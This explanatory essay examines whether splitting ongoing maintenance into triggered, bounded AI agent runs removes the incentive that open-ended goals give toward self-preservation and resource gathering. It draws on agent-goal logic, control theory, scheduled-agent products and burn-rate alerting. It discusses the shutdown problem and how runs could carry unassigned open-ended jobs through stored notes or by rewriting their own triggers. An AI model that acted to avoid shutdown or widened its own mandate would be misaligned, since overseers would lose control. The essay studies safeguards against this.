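# Standing vigilance when maintenance is split into triggered, bounded AI tasks

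## What does it mean to split upkeep into triggered, bounded tasks?

Upkeep is work that keeps something in a required condition, such as keeping a bridge safe, a room clean or a website reachable. Unlike construction, it has no natural end. A builder finishes a bridge, but whoever maintains it has to inspect it every year. AI agents (programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions) can now do a good deal of this work on computer systems. That revives an old worry in AI safety that a capable system with an endless job has a lasting reason to keep itself running and to gather whatever might help. One proposed remedy is to give no AI system the endless job. Instead, a clock or an alarm starts a system when there is something to do, and the system does one limited piece of work and then stops.

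Suppose an online payment service must answer 99.9% of requests. A small program measures errors, and an alert rule starts an AI system, the responder, when errors exceed a limit. The responder has 30 minutes, during which it may restart or add servers. Then it stops, whether or not it has fixed the problem. Each execution of the responder from start to finish is a run. The responder's job is a bounded task, which has a clear end and limits on time, resources and permitted actions. The trigger is the rule or time setting that decides when to start the responder. The standing component is everything that keeps working between runs (the clock, sensors, trigger, and the dispatcher that starts the right responder).

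### Goals that finish and goals that don't

Researchers who program software agents had terms for this well before today's AI models. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) gives the usual definitions. An achievement goal, such as a self-driving car's destination, is one the system discards after reaching it. A maintenance goal is a condition to preserve over time, so the system keeps it even after first meeting it. The standard example is a thermostat's temperature range.

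Much of the detailed work comes from belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming. A BDI agent is a program that stores data about the world (its "beliefs"), a set of goals, and a library of plans from which it picks one to suit the situation. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) uses a Mars rover to illustrate the two kinds of goal. Measuring a particular rock is an achievement goal, while keeping enough charge in the battery to return to base is a maintenance goal. The paper writes a maintenance goal as $\text{maintain}(k, m, S, F)$, which means that once the context $k$ holds, the agent should keep the condition $m$ true until either $S$ or $F$ becomes true. By convention $S$ is called the "success condition", but Harland and his co-authors point out that the name is slightly misleading, because when $S$ becomes true the agent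 has not accomplished anything. The goal has only stopped being relevant, as it would for the payment service if the owner closed the business.

An end date therefore doesn't turn a maintenance goal into an achievement goal. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) even includes an expiry time $t$ in its definition of a maintenance goal, after which the agent drops the goal. No state of the world counts as having finished a maintenance goal.

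### One endless goal, many finite repairs

An agent can pursue a maintenance goal reactively, by restoring a condition $m$ each time it is violated, or proactively, by acting before the violation. In Harland and colleagues' scheme, the agent spends most of its time in a state called Monitoring. If it finds that $m$ is false, it adopts a recovery goal, which ends when $m$ is true again. If it can look ahead and predicts that $m$ will fail, it adopts a preventive goal, which ends when it no longer predicts the failure. Both are achievement goals. After reaching one, the agent returns to Monitoring, the only state that an achievement goal's life cycle lacks.

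The same structure shows up in the logic. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write goals as formulas about how the world unfolds, with $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\Box$ for "always". An achievement goal for a condition $\varphi$ is $\Diamond\varphi$. A maintenance goal is $\Box\varphi$. A reactive maintenance goal, in which the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them, is

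$$\Box(\neg\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\varphi)$$

or "always, if $\varphi$ is false, then eventually $\varphi$". The part in brackets describes a single repair, with an end. So the reactive reading already turns one endless goal into a series of finite ones, with no new technology and no reference to AI safety. But the box at the front is still there. Something has to apply the bracketed rule at every moment, for as long as anyone wants the condition kept.

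People also organise upkeep among themselves this way. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, describe an aircraft operator, Amy, who wants a reliable aircraft. She can adopt a series of achievement goals to service the engine, and hire an engine manufacturer separately for each monthly servicing. The manufacturer then has only finite jobs, while Amy still has the open-ended job of making sure each servicing gets arranged, perhaps with a calendar to remind her.

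The formula for reactive maintenance has two defects. It sets no deadline, so a payment service that went down for a year and then came back would satisfy it. It is also too strict about failures the agent can't prevent. Baral, Eiter and colleagues, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, consider a customer service department whose goal is an empty inbox. If customers send requests faster than anyone could answer them, the inbox never empties and the department fails the formula, however hard it works. They also argue that a cleaner isn't to blame for an untidy room if the room's users keep sending the cleaner away. Under the formula, that cleaner fails just as one who never turns up does.

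Their replacement is *k*-maintainability. An agent *k*-maintains a condition if it can restore the condition within $k$ steps whenever the environment does not interfere during those steps. This comes close to a specification for a responder. In the payment example, $k$ corresponds to the 30 minutes, and the designer needs to know whether the permitted actions can repair every foreseeable breakdown in that time, assuming nothing else breaks meanwhile. Baral and his co-authors give an algorithm that constructs a suitable policy or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time if the designer can list every state of the system. When variables describe the states, as they would for a payment service with hundreds of settings, there are far too many states to list, and the problem becomes exponentially hard in the worst case. Designers of realistic systems will therefore usually have to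 estimate and test whether a time limit is adequate, and will rarely be able to prove it.

Yadav and Sardina (2012) observed in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* that almost all BDI platforms of the time handled only reactive maintenance, in which a goal "re-appears" when something violates it. For example, a robot refuels when its fuel drops below a threshold. Reactive maintenance requires a more conservative threshold. If nobody can predict how much battery a rover's next errand will use, the rover has to turn back at, say, 20% charge so that it can still get home from wherever it is.

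Wu and colleagues measured how much battery foresight saves a simulated rover. The rover visited randomly chosen cells on a 20-by-20 grid, used one unit of battery per move, and could recharge at a depot in the middle. With a capacity of 40 units, the reactive versions had to keep the battery above 20, while the proactive versions only had to keep more than the trip back to the depot would use. All versions visited every location, and with the same scheduler, the proactive rover used less battery. A better scheduler made a bigger difference, since a reactive rover with the new scheduler did better than a proactive one with the old. But where a reactive trigger for the payment service needs a count of errors, a proactive one needs a forecast of tomorrow's traffic, and something has to produce that forecast while no responder is running.

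### Drexler's claim that the management work is bounded too

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presents the most ambitious version of the proposal. It describes advanced AI as comprehensive AI services, a great many systems that perform tasks for people, including developing further services. Together the services would be able to cover everything people want done, and no one system would need a goal larger than its current task. Earlier writing on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had mostly pictured a single agent with a long-range goal of its own.

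In Section 19.6 of the report, he argues that practical tasks are "readily or naturally bounded in scope and duration". Providing a service and developing the system that provides it are separate tasks, and both must be completed without undue cost or delay. He writes that the tasks of managing services are "likewise bounded in scope and duration". These include consulting users about what they want, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring service quality, aggregating data across tasks, and upgrading the service providers. He calls the account a brief sketch, and concludes that systems operating at a superintelligent level could carry out the whole structure of bounded tasks and that it is difficult to think of bounded human goals that some other arrangement would serve more readily.

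Monitoring is the doubtful item on that list. One check of the error rate takes a second, and an audit of last month's errors might take a day, so Drexler is right if he means only that each act of monitoring ends. But the payment service needs watching for as long as it takes payments. To support the stronger claim that nothing endless remains once designers have divided the work, he would need to explain what starts the next check, which Section 19.6 doesn't do. An upgrade is easier to accept as a bounded task because it has an obvious end, though somebody or something still has to decide that one is due.

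Current agent designs show what is left over when upkeep is split into bounded tasks. *Synergy* (2026) presents a general-purpose agent built around an agenda, a stored list of obligations and future actions. A set time or an event triggers an item, which then runs as a session with its own record and outputs. The paper describes the resulting autonomy as "scheduled, explicit, and bounded", and more governable than an agent that is always on. Although each session is bounded, the agenda is durable because the designers wanted the agent to remain present between sessions.

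Apart from safety, there is a practical reason to split upkeep into short runs, which is that this uses agents for work they have so far shown they can do. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that public evidence that agents can complete bounded episodes is substantially stronger than evidence that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

### Why open-ended goals cause concern

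The safety argument starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal. Drexler takes the standard list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. The argument doesn't assume that an AI system has a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". As *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains, a system that has been shut down can't achieve most goals, so staying on is useful whatever the goal.

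Even a finite achievement goal, such as fetching coffee, gives a robot a reason to stay on, but that reason ends once the coffee is on the table. An agent whose goal is to keep the payment service up never reaches that point, because errors go unrepaired during any hour it is switched off. No amount of spare servers, money or administrator passwords is clearly enough either, because over a longer period, rarer failures will occur for which a bit more would have helped.

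*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews a formal version of the argument, a theorem by Turner and colleagues. In the illustration, an agent can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right, or shut down. For most ways of assigning rewards, going into either room is at least as likely to be the best move as shutting down, because shutdown closes off every later option. The result holds however steeply the agent discounts later rewards, so a short-sighted agent is not automatically safe. A real cut-off is different from short-sightedness. If nothing after minute 30 counts towards the responder's task, the responder has no use for minute 31, but it could still have a reason to avoid being switched off at minute ten.

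How much follows from this is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts by accepting that self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals, but argues that without substantial further assumptions, this doesn't make an agent likely to pursue it, let alone cause a catastrophe in doing so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* finds a similar gap in the work of Turner and colleagues, who suggest without extended argument that avoiding shutdown will lead to accumulating resources. So the theory identifies an incentive but doesn't establish that any particular AI system will act on it.

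Bounded tasks are meant to remove the incentive. Drexler argues that for a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing long-term subgoals brings no net benefit and wastes resources, and that developers who train a system for efficiency can train such planning out of it. His example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, however much intelligence it applies. The *Task AGI* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, adds two advantages. A system with limited tasks can ask its user questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as those tasks require. The entry adds the condition that someone solves the safety problems involved in limiting the system's power.

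### Open-ended in duration, in scope, in means

A task can be open-ended in at least three ways, in duration, scope or means, and it can be open-ended in one way but not the others. A thermostat runs with no end date, but people don't worry about it because it watches one number and can only turn the heating on or off. Suppose a company gives an AI system one afternoon to report anything wrong with its network, with permission only to read files. That job is limited in duration and means but open-ended in scope, because there is no fixed list of what counts as a problem. Drexler passes on an example of open-ended means from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The goal of playing the best possible game of chess is narrow, and the game will end, but without a fixed list of permitted actions, that goal could still justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

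Another Alignment Forum entry, *Task goal*, defines a task in nearly the same way, as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" meets none of these conditions. However, limiting effort is not quite the same as limiting means. Deleting a customer database takes so little effort that a limit on effort would allow it, whereas an explicit list of permitted actions would rule it out.

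Endless duration looks fairly harmless by itself. The trouble comes when one system has an endless job, a free choice of means, and enough intelligence to plan with them. In the payment service, the designer has tried to keep these apart. The error counter and the alert rule run for as long as the business does, but they read one number and can only start the responder. The responder can reason about causes that nobody listed in advance, but it has half an hour and two kinds of action. The service still has to stay up for years, and no responder has that as its task. This leaves open whether the open-ended function has gone away or has only moved into the alert rule and whatever keeps the alert rule working, and, if it has moved, whether it is safer there because those parts are simpler.

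## What still has to run all the time?

A responder doesn't run between tasks, so it can't start itself. Something else has to persist to start it, such as a clock, an alarm or a person with a diary. Splitting upkeep into bounded tasks therefore can't remove persistence from a system, and a designer can only choose which part persists and what that part may do.

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small working case. Holloran, a software developer, has eight repositories, which store program code and its history. Five times a day, a Mac mini wakes up and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent sorts reported problems, repairs failing automatic tests, and writes features that Holloran asked for the night before. It submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that Holloran can accept or reject, and the next run picks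 up whatever has changed. Each session is temporary, but the Mac mini, its schedule and the repositories have been in place since the summer, as has Holloran, who still reviews and merges the changes.

### The parts of the standing component

A part can persist either as a running process or as a record on disk that does nothing until a program reads it. The table applies this distinction to the payment service.

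| Part | Job in the payment service | What has to last between runs | Open-ended in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Times the checks and ends a run after 30 minutes | A running process | Duration |
| Sensor | Counts failed requests | A running process, unless each run takes its own measurements | Duration, and scope if its job is to report "anything unusual" |
| Trigger | Compares the error rate with the limit | A running process if it watches a condition, a stored time if it follows a schedule | Duration, and scope if the condition is vague |
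| Event queue | Holds alerts that arrive while the responder is busy | A record, and a process that can add to it | Duration |
| Dispatcher | Starts the right responder | A process, or a program that the trigger can start | Duration, and means if it can write new instructions or hand out new tools |
| Stored state | Holds the schedule and notes from earlier runs | A record | Duration, and scope or means if later runs treat the notes as orders |
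| Permissions | Let the responder restart or add servers | A record, and something that enforces it during runs | Duration, and means if the list isn't fixed |

Every row includes duration. Scope and means appear only with an "if", and each "if" is a design decision. A counter for one kind of error will never detect other problems in the company, but an AI model instructed to watch for anything unusual has no such limit, even if it occupies the same place in the diagram.

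Stored state is the easiest row to get wrong, because a file looks harmless. Suppose a responder finishes its half hour and leaves a note for the next run saying "the database looks fragile, keep an eye on it and do whatever it needs". If the next run follows the note and passes it on, the system has an open-ended job that no designer gave it. The job persists as a line of text even when no program is running. Permissions raise a similar problem. A responder might use an administrator password for only 30 minutes at a time, but the password works all year for anything that gets hold of it.

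### The loop underneath the goals

In agent programming too, an agent that adopts a goal only when it needs one still has to find out when that is. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that takes deadlines into account and was tested in a video game in which characters collect resources. Each desire, or goal, has a precondition that activates it, a condition to achieve, a deadline and a priority, so all the agent's jobs are finite. In the payment service, the precondition would be an error rate above the limit, the condition to achieve would be a rate below it, and the deadline would be 30 minutes.

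But the program that manages these jobs runs in a `while (True)` loop, which repeats until somebody stops the program and expresses in code the $\Box$, or "always", of the reactive-maintenance formula. On each pass, the program activates the desires whose preconditions hold according to its current beliefs. For each newly activated desire, it searches a library for a plan that would meet the deadline, and calls a planner to make one if the library has none. It then advances the active plans, aborting any whose own conditions have failed, and reads the sensors again before the next pass.

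The loop covers only part of the ongoing job. As Traldi and colleagues describe it, activating a desire removes it from the set of waiting desires. If a payment service broke down again the following week, something would have to put the desire back before the loop could respond.

The persistent part also has little discretion. The planner is a separate program that the loop calls as an outside service, and it can only combine actions from a fixed list that gives each action's preconditions, duration and effects. Between calls, the loop reads sensors, compares conditions and tracks how far each plan has got. The library grows with each new plan, so after a year the persistent part could hold many more ready-made responses than its programmer gave it, although they would all use the same permitted actions.

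### Watching, forecasting or keeping time

How much has to run between actions depends on how the system picks the time of the next one. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, gives exact versions of the options. Write $x(t)$ for the state of the system at time $t$, and $t_k$ for the time of the $k$-th action. In an event-triggered system, the next action comes at

$$t_{k+1} = \inf\{\,t > t_k : C(x(t), x(t_k)) > 0\,\},$$

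the first time after $t_k$ when the quantity $C$ becomes positive. For the payment service, $C$ could simply be the current error rate minus the limit. It can also compare the present state with the state at the last action, which is the usual case in control theory.

Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés (2017), in *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus*, show where such a condition comes from. Take a controller that steers a system towards a desired state, and let $V$ measure how far the system still has to go. The controller doesn't know the current state $x$. It acts on its last measurement $\hat{x}$, which differs from the current state by $e = \hat{x} - x$. Then the rate at which $V$ changes satisfies

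$$\dot{V} \le \nabla V(x)\cdot F(x,k(x)) + G(x)\lVert e\rVert .$$

Here $F$ describes how the system moves, $k$ is the control rule, and $G$ is never negative. The first term on the right is negative and represents the progress the controller would make with a fresh measurement. The second represents the progress it may lose by acting on an old one. That loss is zero just after a measurement. The trigger starts a new measurement when the possible loss grows as large as the progress, the last moment when the system is provably not drifting away. The controller updates its action only at those moments, and the system still settles where it should.

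Triggering reduces how often the system acts, but the system still has to watch continuously, because the formula for $t_{k+1}$ refers to $x(t)$ at every moment $t$ until the condition holds. Delimpaltadakis (2022), in *Grasping the Sampling Behaviour of Event-Triggered Control*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, points out that this requires hardware intelligent enough to monitor the condition continuously. This arrangement often suits AI upkeep, since counting errors takes almost no computation and running a large model takes much more. A diagram in *Lecture 14* (2013), from a course on event-based control at KTH, the Swedish technical university, puts the "event detector" and the "control generator" in separate boxes, so the part that detects an event and the part that works out a response can be separate machines.

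On a computer, "continuous" watching usually means frequent checking. If a program checks the payment service every 60 seconds, and a breakdown is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, the program detects it after 30 seconds on average and 60 seconds at worst. For checks every $T$ seconds, the mean delay is $T/2$ and the worst case is $T$, so halving the delay takes twice as many checks. An event trigger that works this way depends on a timer. Alternatively, another system can send a signal when something happens, but then that system has to do the detecting, and something at the receiving end has to listen.

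A self-triggered system does without the watching. At each action it measures the state and sets its own alarm:

$$t_{k+1} = t_k + M(x(t_k)).$$

The function $M$ turns the measurement into a waiting time. Since $M$ uses only the state measured at $t_k$, nothing needs to observe the system until the next action is due. Only a clock and one stored number, the time of that action, need to persist. Delimpaltadakis simplifies the use of $M$ by dividing the possible states into a finite number of regions and calculating a safe waiting time for each in advance. The controller then only has to find which region a measurement falls in.

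A forecast of how quickly a problem could develop replaces constant vigilance. Suppose the payment service stores its records on a disk that is 70% full, the designer wants it never to pass 90%, and it is expected to fill by at most 2 percentage points an hour. The next check can wait $(90-70)/2 = 10$ hours. But if a fault just after the check makes a program write endless error messages, filling the disk at 20 points an hour, the disk reaches the limit in one hour and is completely full half an hour later. It then stays full for eight and a half hours until the next check, because the 10-hour interval was correctly calculated from a growth rate that the fault exceeded.

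Delimpaltadakis handles disturbances by including a bound on them when calculating the wait. A designer could do the same here by assuming growth of up to 20 points an hour, but that shortens the wait at 70% from ten hours to one, which loses most of the saving. The guarantee still holds only for disturbances within the bound, so a fault that fills the disk at 40 points an hour would not be caught in time.

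Self-triggering can also produce impractically short waits. If the disk fills at 1 point an hour while the formula assumes 2, and nobody clears it, the successive waits are 10 hours, 5 hours, 2.5 hours and so on. These waits add up to 20 hours, so the formula schedules infinitely many checks before the disk reaches 90%. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradoxes about dividing a distance forever, and Nowzari and colleagues list ruling it out among the technical difficulties. In practice, the designer sets a minimum wait.

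Time-triggered systems are the simplest. They run at times $t_{k+1} = t_k + T$ with a fixed $T$, so only a clock has to keep running and no watcher is needed. The system makes no forecast from one run to the next, though the designer in effect made a permanent one by choosing $T$. Hourly checks would catch the faulty disk just as it reached the limit, but during the many quiet weeks nearly all of them would find nothing to do.

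### "Always-on" agents that are mostly asleep

Companies now sell this arrangement under names that suggest continuous operation. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide for businesses that want agents to act without waiting for a user's message. The agents it describes spend most of their time asleep. In each run, an agent receives an event, completes its task and saves information about what happened. It then goes back to sleep, and the cycle "repeats indefinitely". The transcript of a run's messages and tool calls is called a session.

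The guide surrounds the agent with five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox that delivers the agent's work to the user. All but the outbox correspond closely to rows of the table above. The inbox is the event queue. Anthropic explains that if every source of events called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. In the simplest version, a handler, usually a web address, writes each event to a durable list, and a worker, usually a background service, reads from it. While the agent is inactive, the handler must still be able to receive events and the worker must be ready to pick them up, but neither needs an AI model.

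Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other businesses on its own network of servers, goes further in keeping an idle agent only as a stored record. Its *Long-running agents* describes an agent as an entity that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". After about two minutes without work, the agent hibernates and uses no computing power until something wakes it. Its name, data and schedule remain in a database. Timers held only in memory are lost, so any schedule that matters must be in the database. A web request, an email, a call from another agent or a stored alarm can wake the agent. Cloudflare's platform then loads the stored data and passes the event to the agent.

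The economic case is that 10,000 agents, each active 1% of the time, need only about 100 running at any moment. The other 9,900 still need something to receive their emails and keep their alarms. Cloudflare's platform does that for all of them at once, which reduces each customer's share of the vigilance. Many schedules can also share one alarm. An agent may have sub-agents with their own schedules, but only the top-level agent has an actual alarm. The software keeps a list of which sub-agent each wake-up belongs to, wakes the top-level agent and passes the call down, so the dispatcher is little more than a lookup table.

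Cloudflare illustrates the design with an agent that manages a project for weeks or months. The agent wakes at nine each morning to check deadlines. When it starts a set of software tests that will take 20 minutes, it stores the job's number and sleeps until the testing system calls back. If an outside service can't call back, the agent checks it at intervals that grow by one minute each time, up to ten minutes. The agent sets its next alarm with one line of arithmetic, so it doesn't need a model to estimate when the job will finish.

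Before it sleeps, the agent can also store a summary of what it was doing and what should happen next, such as telling the team and scheduling a retry in an hour if the job fails. A note like this could carry an open-ended job from run to run. Cloudflare's example stays bounded because it concerns one job with two possible outcomes, but the database would store a vaguer instruction just as well.

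An agent that lasts for months also accumulates finished tasks, old conversations and records of past schedules, so the standing component needs upkeep of its own. For this, the example agent has another triggered task, scheduled for midnight, which archives tasks that finished more than 30 days ago.

### Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT and Claude

Ordinary users can now set up similar systems by typing a request. OpenAI gave such tasks their own page in ChatGPT in June 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run at set times and others that respond to events in Gmail, the workplace chat service Slack, or GitHub, where programmers store and review code. For an event-triggered task, the user reviews a trigger, a condition and a prompt. The trigger and condition belong to the standing component,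 and the prompt is the responder's assignment. A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day.

In ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, the AI model is the sensor and the trigger as well as the responder. For example, a user can ask to be told when a parcel has been delivered, and ChatGPT then checks the user's Gmail every hour. A clock is still the only thing that runs between checks, but the model decides what counts as a "relevant update" instead of relying on a fixed condition. A run can use up part of the user's allowance even if it posts no update, because the model still has to do its processing.

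Recurring tasks on ChatGPT's paid plans can run at most once an hour, which is fine for checking on parcels. If traffic is steady, the payment service's 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of complete failure in 30 days. Hourly checks would detect a breakdown after 30 minutes on average and 60 at most, so a breakdown that started just after a check could exceed the 30-day allowance before the responder had started.

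Claude Code's `/loop` command, which Anthropic documents in detail, offers all three kinds of triggering. If the user gives an interval, the agent runs on a fixed schedule. If not, Claude chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run, based on what it has just observed. Claude may instead start a background script that watches for changes and sends back each line of output. When Claude chooses the delay, the function $M$ is a language model's judgement, and experiments have begun to test how good that judgement is. The fixed limits help whether it is good or bad. The one-minute minimum rules out Zeno behaviour, and the one-hour maximum prevents the faulty disk from being left unattended for ten hours because of a forecast.

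Self-triggering has another weakness, because the series ends if a run doesn't schedule the next one. Claude Code has a fallback for this. If a run neither schedules another nor stops the loop, the software schedules one wake-up about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends only if that run doesn't schedule another either. Recurring tasks of this kind also expire after seven days so that a forgotten loop can't go on forever. A user who wants the upkeep to continue must create the task again, which makes the user the standing component for renewal.

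The scheduler can run in several places. A `/loop` task depends on one inside Claude Code, which checks for due tasks every second and stops when the user closes the session. The desktop app checks its schedule once a minute, but Anthropic warns that it does so only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Claude's cloud tasks run on servers belonging to Anthropic or the user's organisation, and continue when the laptop is closed. Scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, now normally run remotely too, although some that users created before 6 October still run on their own computers (*Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*). Remote tasks continue when the user turns off the laptop, but they still depend on a computer that someone else keeps on.

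### Keeping discretion out of the part that persists

Something has to run all the time, but it doesn't need the freedom to choose how to respond. The cloud tasks that Anthropic describes come close to the payment example. When errors cross a threshold, a monitoring tool calls a task's web address, and Claude starts a new session, investigates, and drafts a fix for a person to review. The monitoring tool holds a token, a kind of password, that can only start that one task. The tool can pass along the text of the alert, but the text arrives labeled as untrusted data, and Claude is not supposed to follow instructions in it unless instructed to in the task's saved prompt. An attacker who stole the token could start unwanted investigations but could not use it to restart a server.

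The saved prompt also has limited authority. It gives the run its assignment, but it can't count as the user's consent to an action that needs approval during the run. Anthropic also hides some passwords from the responder. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced scheduled runs together with "vaults" for stored settings, and according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026), the agents can use keys to outside services without ever seeing them in readable form. The key remains stored after the agent's run ends, but the agent can't copy it into its notes for a later run.

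Default settings can undo some of this. A new cloud task gets write access to every outside service the user has connected to Claude, until the user removes the ones the task doesn't need. Cloud runs also normally start in a mode where a second AI model allows or blocks many of the actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. This doesn't limit the run to a fixed list of permitted actions, though it may be a sensible filter.

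A timer that runs all the time can repeatedly start open-ended work if its saved prompt is open-ended. If the user of `/loop` provides no instructions, Claude follows Anthropic's built-in ones, which are to continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request and, when nothing else is pending, make cleanup passes such as hunting for bugs. Nobody can list every bug in advance, so the timer keeps starting a job with open-ended scope. Anthropic instead limits the actions Claude may take. Claude may not start new initiatives outside those instructions, and it may delete or publish something only to continue work that the session has already authorised.

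The separation is most at risk when a run can edit the standing component. A responder that could rewrite its own trigger and prompt could set the limits of its own discretion. In the desktop app, a Claude task can change its own schedule or prompt, but Anthropic requires the user to start that run by hand and approve each change.

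## How simple can the trigger be and still catch what matters?

The trigger in the payment example makes a single comparison, between an error rate and a limit. If it misses a breakdown, the responder never starts, but a trigger that fires at every brief disturbance keeps the responder running all day, and then splitting up the maintenance achieves little. Whether one comparison is enough depends mainly on how easily a program can measure the condition the owner wants to maintain.

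### Symptoms and causes

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's book on running large online services, separates symptoms (what is broken) from causes (why it is broken). Failed requests are a symptom. The cause may be a database that refuses connections, a full disk, a bad software update or a damaged cable. A designer who writes one rule per cause will always miss some causes. A single rule that counts failed requests can catch all of these faults without the designer having to list them, because they all make requests fail. Google recommends spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes.

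A simple trigger suits a split system because it only has to establish that something is wrong, and the responder can work out what. Google's chapter recommends the same division for human engineers, with an alert waking someone only if the response requires intelligence.

A symptom rule fires only once customers are affected. A payment service whose disk is 89% full answers requests normally, and it may still do so at 99%. Google calls monitoring from the outside "fairly useless" for problems that are imminent but haven't begun. So the designer adds a few rules for particular causes, such as a forecast of when the disk will be full. Each is simple, but together they start to form the list that the symptom rule was meant to avoid.

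A more serious limit appears when the goal is to keep the code secure rather than to keep the service answering. A program with a security hole keeps answering requests even while an attacker uses the hole. Google gives the example of a software update that drops the access rules, so that anyone can read private content. The error count might even fall, since the server no longer refuses anybody. A service that charges every customer twice could also have an error rate of zero. Google notes that only an end-to-end test can detect when a server reports success but sends the wrong content.

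A designer can still write simple checks for security. A small program could request a private page every minute without logging in, and raise an alarm if the page arrives. But that check finds only one hole, which somebody has already thought of. To find the others, a responder has to read the code and reason about how an attacker might misuse it. The natural trigger for "keep the code secure" is therefore a clock that starts an audit every night, perhaps with an extra audit after each change to the code. This trigger is as simple as possible, but only because it doesn't detect anything. The responder has to do all the detection, which makes its task open-ended, and a hole that appears just after one audit stays open at least until the next.

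### Burn rates

The obvious rule works badly even when the symptom is easy to count. The payment service's 99.9% target allows an error rate of 0.1% over 30 days. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* about turning such targets (service-level objectives) into alerts, begins with a rule that fires when the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. This rule detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds. However, ten minutes at 0.1% use up only 0.02% of the 30-day allowance, so the rule could fire 144 times a day for a service that is meeting its target. If each alert started a 30-minute AI task, that would be 72 hours of AI work per day.

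The rule gets worse if it waits to see whether the errors last. If it fires only after errors have stayed above the limit for an hour, a total outage will have used 140% of the month's allowance by then. A service that fluctuates may never trigger it. In Google's example, the rule requires ten uninterrupted minutes of errors, and a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The rule never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the allowance, so the month's allowance is gone within an hour and a half.

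Google's solution is to measure how fast the service is spending its allowance. The burn rate $B$ is the actual error rate divided by the permitted one. At $B = 1$ the allowance lasts exactly 30 days, and at $B = 10$ it lasts three. The rule fires when the average burn rate over a window of length $w$ exceeds a threshold $b$. If traffic is steady and errors start suddenly at a constant rate, the average climbs in proportion to the time since they started, and the rule fires after

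$$t = \frac{b}{B}\,w \quad \text{if } B > b, \text{ and never otherwise.}$$

By then the service has used a share $bw/(30\text{ days})$ of its allowance, whatever the error rate. Google suggests starting with a threshold of 14.4 over one hour (2% of the allowance) and a threshold of 6 over six hours (5%), both of which page an engineer. A third rule, with a threshold of 1 over three days, opens a ticket for the next working day.

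| Error rate | Allowance gone after | One-hour rule fires after | Six-hour rule fires after | Three-day rule fires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 minutes | 52 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 10% | 7.2 hours | 8.6 minutes | 22 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 1% | 3 days | Never | 3.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 0.2% | 15 days | Never | Never | 36 hours |

The one-hour rule is not enough on its own. A steady error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10, which is below the threshold of 14.4, so the service would use up its month's allowance in three days without triggering the rule. The six-hour rule catches the same fault after 3.6 hours. Together, the three rules cover everything from a total outage to a slow loss of the allowance, and none of them refers to a cause.

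Two problems matter more when the responder is an AI than when it is a person. The first is that old errors stay in the one-hour average for up to an hour after a repair, so the rule keeps firing. An engineer would notice that the service is working again, but a dispatcher that starts a responder whenever the rule fires would send one after another to fix a healthy service, and one of them might restart a server for no reason. Google adds a second window, a twelfth as long as the first, and the rule fires only if the burn rate is too high over both. The one-hour alert then stops about five minutes after the errors do. The second problem is that a total outage sets off all three rules within minutes, so the dispatcher has to treat the alerts as one event or it will put three responders to work on the same servers.

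Once the one-hour rule is in place, a faster trigger would help little. In a total outage, detection takes 52 seconds and a full run takes 30 minutes, which together use about 31 minutes of the 43-minute monthly allowance. Instant detection would save less than a minute.

The method needs plenty of requests to count. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure makes the hourly error rate 10% and sets off the alarm, though a single request can fail for many unimportant reasons. Google's remedies include artificial requests, but these can hide a fault that affects only real customers. No trigger is fast enough for very strict targets. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses up the month's error allowance in 26 seconds, which is shorter than many monitoring systems take between measurements. Google advises changing the service instead, for example by releasing each update to 1%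 of users first, so that a fatal bug would take 43 minutes to use up the allowance.

### The price of fewer false alarms

False alarms cause trouble even when each one is harmless. Google's team for Bigtable, its large-scale database, once received so many alerts that engineers spent their time sorting them and often missed the few problems that affected users. The team switched off its email alerts and relaxed its performance target until it had fixed the underlying faults. An AI responder doesn't get tired of alarms, but every unnecessary run costs money and gives it another chance to break something.

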